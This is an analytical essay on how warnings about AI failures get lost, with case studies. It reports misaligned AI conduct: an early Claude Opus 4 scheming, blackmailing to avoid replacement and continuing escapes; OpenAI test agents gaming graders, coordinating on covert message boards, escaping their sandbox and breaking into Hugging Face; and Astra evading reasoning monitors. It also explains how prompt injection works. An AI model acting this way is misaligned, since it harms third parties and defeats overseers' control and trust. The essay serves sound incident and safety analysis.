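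The hardest distinction is between a warning that managers didn't accept and one that they accepted but didn't act on. A manager who never replied may have thought the problem trivial, or may have agreed and then lost an argument about the release date. Meeting minutes, a severity rating in a bug tracker or a refused request for more staff might show which happened. Without such records, we can only record the warning as "stopped at acceptance or action".

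At the last step, a change may have fixed the reported problem but left a similar one in place. The warning may then match the failure less closely than it first seemed to. Test results from before and after the change are the best evidence of what it fixed.

Warnings about the same failure can stop at different steps. The forum post about Sydney seems to have stopped at the second step, with customer service. If Daniel Kokotajlo's second-hand account is right, other reports from India reached the joint safety board and stopped at acceptance or action. Better handling of customer complaints would have helped only with the forum post.

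### How published frameworks treat causes

Most published schemes for classifying the causes of AI incidents begin with the system. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, classify what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults made it fail, such as training data that did not represent the real world. They tried the scheme on 41 incidents, assigning an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. Because outsiders seldom know the cause, each one is marked "known" or "potential", and 51 per cent were only potential. The same two labels would be just as useful for recording where a warning stopped. But the scheme has no category for warnings, and they acknowledge that they had so far considered only the perspective of machine learning engineers.

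Other classification schemes cover more than the technology. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a causal taxonomy from MIT sorts cases by who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The European Commission's draft reporting template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" A company could answer both fully without mentioning that an employee had predicted the failure.

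*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces the causes of an incident from how developers built the agent, through the task, tools and information it had, to errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. In one of its examples, an attacker's email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. The possible causes include weak filtering of inputs, the email itself and Copilot's failure to tell the attacker's commands from the user's. An investigator would need staff messages as well as the agent's logs to find out whether anyone at Microsoft had raised the risk.

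The paper took some of its approach from aviation, where investigators use HFACS, a scheme with four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that made an unsafe act likely, and the unsafe act itself. Investigators can record that a manager ignored a warning at either of the first two levels.

The five steps most closely resemble STAMP, a model of accidents by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which *When AI Fails, What's Next?* summarises. STAMP describes an organisation as a hierarchy in which instructions go down and feedback comes up. In this model, accidents happen when safety limits are missing or nobody enforces them, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. A warning is a form of feedback, so a memo that never reaches a manager is missing feedback in Leveson's terms. STAMP also covers whether the rules and instructions from above were adequate, which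 the five steps leave out.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give a reason to be wary of looking for a single break. They study the properties of the whole system near an accident instead of a root cause. One theory they draw on holds that a good safety record makes an organisation complacent, so small departures from the rules come to seem normal. In such an organisation, a manager who dismissed a warning may have been following a habit that built up over years. I think we can still use the five steps, but only to find where a warning stopped. Why it stopped there is a separate question, whose answer may well lie in the organisation's history.

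### Checking whether two sorters agree

Two people should apply these rules to the same failures without seeing each other's answers. If they sort the failures into different groups, the results depend on who did the sorting.

Suppose two sorters label 20 cases and agree on 14, or 70 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose each sorter calls 8 cases foreseen but not acted on, 6 foreseeable but missed, 4 foreseen and handled, and 2 unforeseeable. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both choose the first label 0.4 × 0.4 of the time, the second 0.3 × 0.3, and so on. The chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, or 30 per cent.

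Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Here the sorters achieved 57 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance, which does not mean that 57 per cent of their answers were right.

Our two sorters' agreement score of 0.57 is close to the 0.58 that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports for its coders' judgments of whether an incident deserved a "worst-case" flag. The paper calls that agreement moderate and treats the flags as indicative only. It cites a convention for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, under which firm conclusions need more than 0.80 and tentative ones need at least 0.67. By that standard, our sorters could discuss individual cases but shouldn't publish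 the share of failures in each group as a finding.

The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 cases. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.86, which excludes zero but means the rules might be poor or quite good. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a kappa of 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so the data could not rule out agreement by chance.

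Two sorters can also agree on most cases but disagree about every case in a rare group. Suppose each calls just one of the 20 cases unforeseeable, but they choose different ones. They still agree on whether a case was unforeseeable in 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent. Chance alone would give 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. Anyone who reports how many AI failures were unforeseeable should therefore give the agreement for that group separately.

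The disagreements are often more useful than the total. If all six of our sorters' disagreements were about whether a team could have found the problem at reasonable cost, the sorters should write a clearer rule for cost. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used this approach on 156 AI service failures. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of them, settled their differences and revised the rules. In a later check of 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89.

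The check should use new cases. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers compared a language model's labels with their own. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76, below their target. After they rewrote the model's instructions, it rose to 0.97, but they had retested on the same 100 incidents. Some of that gain may have come from fitting the instructions to those incidents.

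Perfect agreement between two people doesn't make their classifications right. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels and matched all of them. In two of the incidents, an AI had made up legal advice or citations. Both people classified these by the legal consequence, although the mechanism pointed to a different class. Classifying them by mechanism could have been just as defensible.

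## Warnings that were acted on

A failure counts as "foreseen and handled" only if there is a dated warning, a change that somebody made because of it, and evidence that the harm decreased. The last is the hardest to find, because a fix that works usually leaves no failure to study.

When people act on a warning and the failure doesn't happen, we also have no failure to compare with the warning. The best substitute is a demonstration, such as a test in which the system did what the warning described. Without one, we can't tell whether they prevented the failure or it was never going to happen.

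### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose a company fixes a fault in a chatbot, and the fault hurts nobody in the following year. If it would otherwise have hurt two people a year on average, at random times, there was a 14 per cent chance of a year without injuries even if the fix did nothing. If it would have hurt five, the chance was under 1 per cent. A year without injuries is therefore good evidence that the fix worked only if the harm would otherwise have been frequent. We seldom know how often it would have occurred, especially if the company changed the system before releasing it.

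Running the same test before and after the change gives better evidence, but a safeguard that catches all of 300 test cases could still miss about 1 per cent of such cases in use (the usual rule of thumb, at 95 per cent confidence, is three divided by the number of tests). That could be many misses in a product with millions of users. The test cases also have to resemble what users and attackers will do.

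Companies run most of these tests themselves and have an interest in reporting success. In three of the four cases below, nearly all the evidence that the harm decreased comes from the company that made the fix.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of new Windows laptops that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall takes frequent screenshots so that users can search what they have seen on screen.

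The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Microsoft's Recall running early and found that it was saving the text of almost everything on the screen to a database in the user's own folder. He described this in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which appeared at least 17 days before the launch, since Willison (2024) linked to it on 1 June. Microsoft had stressed that the data was encrypted, but Beaumont pointed out that this helps only if somebody steals the laptop. While the owner is signed in, the computer decrypts the data for any program the owner runs, including a malicious one.

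Beaumont tested this on his own machine with a common type of data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had taken the Recall data. Beaumont advised Microsoft to withdraw the feature, rework it and release it later. He held back the technical details to give the company time.

On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to require a face, fingerprint or PIN check before anyone could search it, and to decrypt the screenshots only after that check. Six days later it pulled Recall from the launch, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesign that keeps the data and its encryption keys in an isolated part of the computer's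 memory. An internal team had spent months attacking the new version, and an outside firm had also tested it. Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025.

Microsoft attributed the first changes to "a clear signal" that it could improve privacy and security. It did not credit the researchers, and it didn't answer follow-up questions about their work from The Record, a security news site. UK regulators were also looking into Recall, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024), so Beaumont can't take all the credit. But the changes address his objections to the default setting, the unprotected database and decryption at sign-in so closely that the security criticism very probably caused them.

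It is harder to say whether the harm fell, because the first version was never generally released and there are no thefts to count. The best evidence is a later attack on the redesign. Alexander Hagenah, who had released a tool for extracting Recall data in June 2024, reported a new weakness to Microsoft in March 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Hagenah considered the encryption sound but found that the program that displays the screenshots runs outside the isolated area. Once the user had passed the identity check, malware running under their account could collect the content from that program. Hagenah also reported getting some screenshots and other data without the check.

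Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying Recall was working as documented. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft. Microsoft had written in 2024 that the display program was outside the protected area. But it had also written that the design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, and Hagenah's tool does something very similar.

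A narrower version of Beaumont's main objection therefore still holds. But an attacker can no longer get the data just by copying a readable file, and people who never turn Recall on have no screenshots to steal. The redesign reduced the harm without preventing it, which is enough to classify the case as "foreseen and handled".

### GPT-4o's imitation of its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o takes in speech and produces speech directly, without a separate program to read its answers aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 8 August 2024) disclosed that in rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally spoken in a voice like the user's. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes one example, in which the model shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice similar to the speaker's. A model that can copy voices could also help fraudsters impersonate people.

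OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, recorded by actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice as the model speaks and cuts off the output if it isn't the chosen one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice. About 4 per cent of the outputs it flagged in English, and about 5 per cent in other languages, were flagged by mistake, so some conversations end unnecessarily.

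These are the clearest results of the four cases. They show that the classifier catches the fault, but the model still has it. OpenAI reports a perfect score without giving the number of test clips, so we can't calculate how many imitations might still get through.

The link between warning and change is less clear. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, its earlier voice-copying system, that people could use such tools for deliberate impersonation, and it might have restricted the voices without the warning. More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, but the system card doesn't state whether one of them or an employee first heard the imitation, or when. I would count the case as handled, but note that the discovery is undated.

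### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine a version of Claude Opus 4 saved before training had finished. This early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the early version wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

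Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the finished model in 2025. Its own staff had also seen the snapshot obey harmful system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message), and Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour on this fault. The staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training. In one test, a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final version did so about as rarely as older Claude models.

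Anthropic therefore did not release the version that Apollo had advised against. It is unclear whether the fix removed the deception as well as the obedience. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so a less obedient model would probably do better. But Anthropic had no results from those tests for the final version. It inferred from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. It also accepted that obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely".

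In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on LessWrong, gives a better reason for a second test: testers can miss subtler faults because they blame an obvious one for everything they see. Its author still thought the release was quite unlikely to pose any catastrophic risk.

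Some related behaviour remained. In a test where the final model could only blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. It also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed the escape was already under way. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and relied on its security and the model's general reluctance to start an escape.

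People could reasonably disagree about whether this warning counts as acted on. The obedience fault was foreseen and fixed, although Anthropic might well have fixed it without Apollo. Anthropic also made a change, but whether it reduced the deception that Apollo measured is unproven. Repeating Apollo's tests would have settled much of the doubt.

### The slower release of Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical under the company's Preparedness Framework if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, so it had decided in advance that such a finding would require stronger safeguards.

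OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the conclusion was reached the previous night. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

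Further tests confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The release was a few weeks late, according to Fortune (2026). At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, had full access to Astra's cyber abilities.

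It is difficult to tell how much of the delay the warning caused, because OpenAI's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the warning and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. The changes easiest to trace to Astra's own test results are the extra monitoring, which began on 7 August, and the limits on access.

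In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests that used tricks to get round its rules, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

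These figures compare Astra with Sol, so they don't show what the delay achieved. For that, OpenAI would have to compare the released Astra with the early August version, which may already have behaved better than Sol. One safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning, has also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol had, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

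Nobody can count the attacks that criminals would have carried out if Astra had been released without safeguards. The delay and the new safeguards are well documented, but there isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that they prevented anything.

### Prompt injection and partial fixes

In each of these cases, the company knew of a change that would at least reduce the problem. Prompt injection has only partial remedies so far, if any. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on as a single text, so if someone hides an instruction in the material, the model may follow it.

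The security company Preamble privately reported the vulnerability now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) also dates the first report to that month. The public learned of the vulnerability in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to messages about remote work, and users quickly got it to threaten the president.

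The next day, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he did not know how to stop prompt injection attacks reliably. He argued that no number of tests could prove a defence reliable, because an attacker might always find a new wording. Each new version of a model could also bring new weaknesses.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could take control of Bing's chatbot by hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot read for someone else. They predicted that attackers would also hide instructions in emails to steal data through AI assistants, and warned that effective defences were lacking.

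That prediction fits the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The prediction would score 2 each for mechanism, setting and consequence, and at least 1 for system, since Greshake and colleagues had listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the new products. It would score 0 for remedy, because they called for better defences but had none to offer, so the warning contained no fix for Microsoft to apply. The total of 7 or 8 is still a strong match.

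Companies have fixed many individual weaknesses. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records one that the security firm reported in April 2025 and OpenAI then addressed. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol, though Astra may still be vulnerable.

Prompt injection may never be completely fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can stop SQL injection by making the database treat some text purely as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, because it only predicts what text comes next.

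Partial fixes can look more effective than they are. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attackers also learn from their failures, although a company that watches for failed attempts may catch the attackers early.

The alternative is to limit the damage a deceived model can do. David C recommends that a model reading somebody's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open the user's private files, however cleverly the email was written. But many people want an assistant precisely so that it can read their email and use their files. The Record reports that the person behind one proposed solution acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

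The main decision is often whether to release a particular product with particular powers. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. I think this is also the right way to judge how a warning was handled. Someone with the power to stop the release should have weighed the remaining risk beforehand and, if it was too high, removed the dangerous powers or withheld the feature. A translation tool with no access to private data may need little more than a filter, but an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send out private files needs much more than a better filter.

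All software has flaws and people still benefit from using it, so a company may be right to accept a known risk. But if data then leaks and the partial fixes had not clearly reduced the harm, the failure was still foreseen but not acted on.

The public can seldom check how a company weighed a risk. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison's biggest complaint was the lack of detail about prompt injection (*Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, then discussed the problem at length on Twitter. OpenAI clearly knew about the risk, but to judge whether it had handled it, we would need to know which powers it considered giving the browser and why it chose the ones it did.

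### What the handled cases share

All four cases where a warning was acted on included a concrete demonstration, which is much harder for managers to dispute than a prediction. Beaumont lost real data to malware, GPT-4o spoke in a user's voice, Apollo recorded the snapshot's deceptions, and Astra produced working attacks.

The warnings also easily reached the companies that could act on them. In three cases the company that controlled the release had run the tests or paid for them. Beaumont was an outsider, but he published before the launch and Microsoft was reading the criticism. The individuals who made the decisions are harder to identify. Pavan Davuluri, a Microsoft vice president, announced the first changes to Recall, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe their decisions as the company's. Naming the decision-maker may well help inside a company, but these cases can't establish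 that.

In at least two cases the company could tolerate a delay, though not always easily. Microsoft could sell its laptops on 18 June without Recall. OpenAI reported that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Astra still came out within a month of the announcement. We don't know how much time the fixes to GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 took.

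These features may be just as common among warnings that companies ignored. Preamble told OpenAI about prompt injection months before it became public, and vivid demonstrations appeared in the first week after it did, yet companies kept releasing vulnerable products. With Recall and Astra, the companies knew what work they had to finish before the release. Prompt injection still has no complete fix, so a company that decided in 2022 to wait for one could not have released its product yet.

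## Warnings inside OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's computers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on test copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of the usual safeguards. They still count as a deployed system because their actions harmed computers outside the company. Other laboratories reported testing accidents that year, but this case has an unusually full record of what staff saw beforehand and what they did about it.

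The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not intended to exist, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly looking for a way to trick the scoring program.

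Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company chose what to include, although several of its disclosures are unflattering.

### Late May: messages and internet access

On 12 May an agent that was missing a file for its task left a note in an internal software service, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet from tasks that should have had no access to it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the internet access.

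The team had therefore completed the first of the five steps, noticing the problem. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board in early July, almost six weeks later. The team may have told a research manager who could have stopped the work. Without evidence of that, the best reading is that the process failed at the second step and the information never reached the people who needed it.

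Two even closer warning signs seem to have gone unnoticed. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's credential, already exposed online, to look for a file on Hugging Face's site. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a storage area there. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in. Nobody is on record as having noticed either episode at the time, and OpenAI could reconstruct them later only because it had kept the logs.

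A pause in late May might have produced a less dangerous model, as well as giving the security staff more time. The research model behind most of the attack had access to the message board and the internet during training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. In some cases training had rewarded agents for results they got by probing systems outside their task.

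### 27 June: the alert

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This signal got further than the one in May. Somebody noticed the activity and reported it to people whose job was to respond. The signal failed at the third step, acceptance, because they did not consider it serious enough to stop the run.

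We don't know why they gave that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test, or that the network's other defences would hold. They also may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before, as OpenAI does not report that the responders discovered this on 27 June.

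Some of what the responders discovered was also not passed on. They knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it a week later. Even if the decision to continue was reasonable, the information behind it should have reached more people.

### 4 to 7 July: the outage and the repairs

The agents' heavy use of the shared service crashed it late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they rebuilt it, removed a credential that many tasks had shared, and closed the weaknesses they found. They also reported a flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

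Here the process went through the first four steps but failed at the fifth, because the fix didn't keep agents off the internet. It seemed to work at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But agents were on the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and later that day they set up a new message board. They had found other weaknesses, at least one of which nobody had known about.

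The repairs dealt with the software, but there is no sign that anyone changed the models or asked why they kept doing this. OpenAI reports that neither the message board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders" at the time. If leaders thought a test had exposed a few bugs, it was sensible to fix them and restart, but knowing that agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around their restrictions would have given them good reason to expect the agents to try again.

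OpenAI's later account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, fits this explanation. The company acknowledges that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only afterwards as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. The account doesn't say that the staff who made the early July repairs thought the same way, but their choice of repairs suggests that they did.

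### 8 to 20 July: the break-in and its discovery

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, four days after testing resumed, and OpenAI did not notice it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July.

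Staff stopped the test within hours on 19 July, when they judged it necessary, so a technical obstacle is unlikely to explain why the earlier run continued. The comparison is not entirely fair to the staff on duty on 27 June, because the July alert concerned more serious activity than the one in June.

### The employees' emails

In September the New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. This account comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of part of the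 Times article.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its development and needed to improve its safety work faster. In the summarised reply, Pusateri does not dispute the emails or identify anything OpenAI did because of them.

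The emails reached top executives, which completed the second step. It is less clear whether the executives rejected the concern or accepted it and put the schedule first. The reported reply was about timing and contained no denial that monitoring was poor, which suggests that they accepted the concern but didn't act on it. But a busy executive could reply that way without having considered the concern, so "stopped at acceptance or action" is the safer label.

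As predictions of the failure, the emails earn 2 points for setting, because they were about internal tests. They earn 1 for system, because they were about the models that were the company's newest when the employees wrote, and 1 for mechanism, because poor monitoring allowed the agents to continue but did not cause them to break in. The implied remedy, closer monitoring, earns 1 or 2, depending on how specific the employees were.

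The emails are hard to score on consequence. Business Standard's account mentions a worry about securing the models, which could mean keeping them from attacking other computers or keeping thieves from stealing them, so a judge could give 0 or 1. The total is between 5 and 7, but a warning needs at least 1 point for consequence to count as a match. Whether the emails predicted the failure therefore depends on their exact wording, which the public hasn't seen. Their exact date matters too, because an email sent after the sightings in late May would have given executives much more to check than one sent in February.

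Other warnings at OpenAI are easier to exclude because they concerned the security of the company's secrets. Staff had complained for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain these secrets, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

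Those complaints were about people stealing from OpenAI, but in July OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaints didn't predict that attack, which had a different cause and did a different kind of harm, though they may support a broader criticism of the company's priorities.

### Where each signal stopped

| Signal | Last step completed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use exposed Hugging Face credentials, May | None | Noticed |
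| A team sees the message board and internet access, late May | Noticed | Passed on |
| Network alert, 27 June | Passed on | Accepted as serious |
| Takeover of the shared service, 5 July | Acted on | Fixed |
| Employees' emails, months before the break-in | Passed on | Acceptance or action |

No single improvement would have been enough in all five cases. Better monitoring might have caught the use of exposed credentials in May, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and the staff let the test continue. A stricter rule for on-call staff would not have helped in late May if the team never contacted them. The people making the repairs in July needed better information about the agents' behaviour, which others in the company already had.

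### What a fair judge would have recognised

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it might have reacted sooner to some of the early signals. This assessment may be too generous to the company, depending on the signal.

The note of 12 May would have looked harmless to almost anyone, because it showed an agent asking for a file. A judge who saw only that note would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

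The internet access that the internal team saw in late May was different because OpenAI had disallowed it, which meant that the barrier around the test had failed. Some research tasks were allowed to use the internet, so a connection alone was not alarming. But a fair judge would have wanted somebody to investigate this one before more training, even without any idea of what the agents might do next.

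The decision on 27 June is the hardest to judge. The test required agents to hack systems, and OpenAI had turned off the usual cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities, so a network scan was much less surprising than it would be in an office. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and found harmless. If there were many, the decision to let the test continue would be easier to understand.

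However, the responders had already done the difficult part. They knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, neither of which the test required. Stopping the run would also have caused fairly little disruption. In July OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests for about two days to make repairs, and nothing in its report suggests lasting damage to the research. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have been the right decision, though a competent person could have disagreed.

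By 5 July the problem was much harder to dispute. Agents had taken control of a service that many other tasks relied on, and OpenAI treated this as a security incident. Its mistake was to restart before it understood how the agents had behaved. Evidence was available in the models' written reasoning, which was often explicit about trying to deceive the program that graded them. Responders would probably have found the message board by checking a sample of the agents that had used the service.

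Evidence from outside OpenAI should also have made the idea of a harmless software fault less convincing. According to The Decoder, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. It had also been known for years that models sometimes cheat on tests. These findings were too general to count as predictions of this failure.

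The attack still surprised specialists. One of the outside investigators called it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That is good evidence that few people expected hundreds of agents to attack a company together, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI's responders should have seen, because the investigator had not seen the alerts in June and July before the attack.

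The classification depends on how we describe the failure. If we describe it as "agents leave their test and enter computers without permission", the findings of 27 June match it well. They would score 2 each for mechanism, system and setting, and at least 1 for consequence, because the agents were already moving through OpenAI's own network. Under this description, the failure counts as foreseen but not acted on, because the repairs after 5 July did not prevent or clearly reduce the harm.

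If we describe the failure as "hundreds of agents cooperate to attack another company", no public warning matches it, and it counts as foreseeable but missed. The first description seems better, because people could see that the test should stop without guessing the victim or the number of agents, and stopping it would have prevented the attack whichever company the agents had chosen. But someone sorting failures carefully would record both groups.

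### Limits on the outside investigation

The main outside investigation, by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not establish who knew what because its terms excluded most of the question. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in late May. Virtually all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

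The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents and the data. Several said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Their accounts support OpenAI's timeline but don't show which employees knew about the tendency in May and which learned of it during the investigation.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotation of the models' reasoning to thirty excerpts. METR found no important removal that the report failed to disclose. METR's report and OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day, but METR did not see OpenAI's before publication and did not check its claims. METR's report therefore cannot be used to confirm OpenAI's account of the alerts.

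The investigators got access to a much larger set of transcripts only on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, ten days before they published. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that Sol's summaries may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models.

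METR praised OpenAI for answering questions and repeatedly sharing more data. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its choices about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. That compromise seems reasonable for learning how the agents behaved, but it leaves the decisions of OpenAI's managers almost unexamined.

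Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The subpoena could force OpenAI to hand over the exchange behind the advice of 27 June or the full text of the employees' emails.

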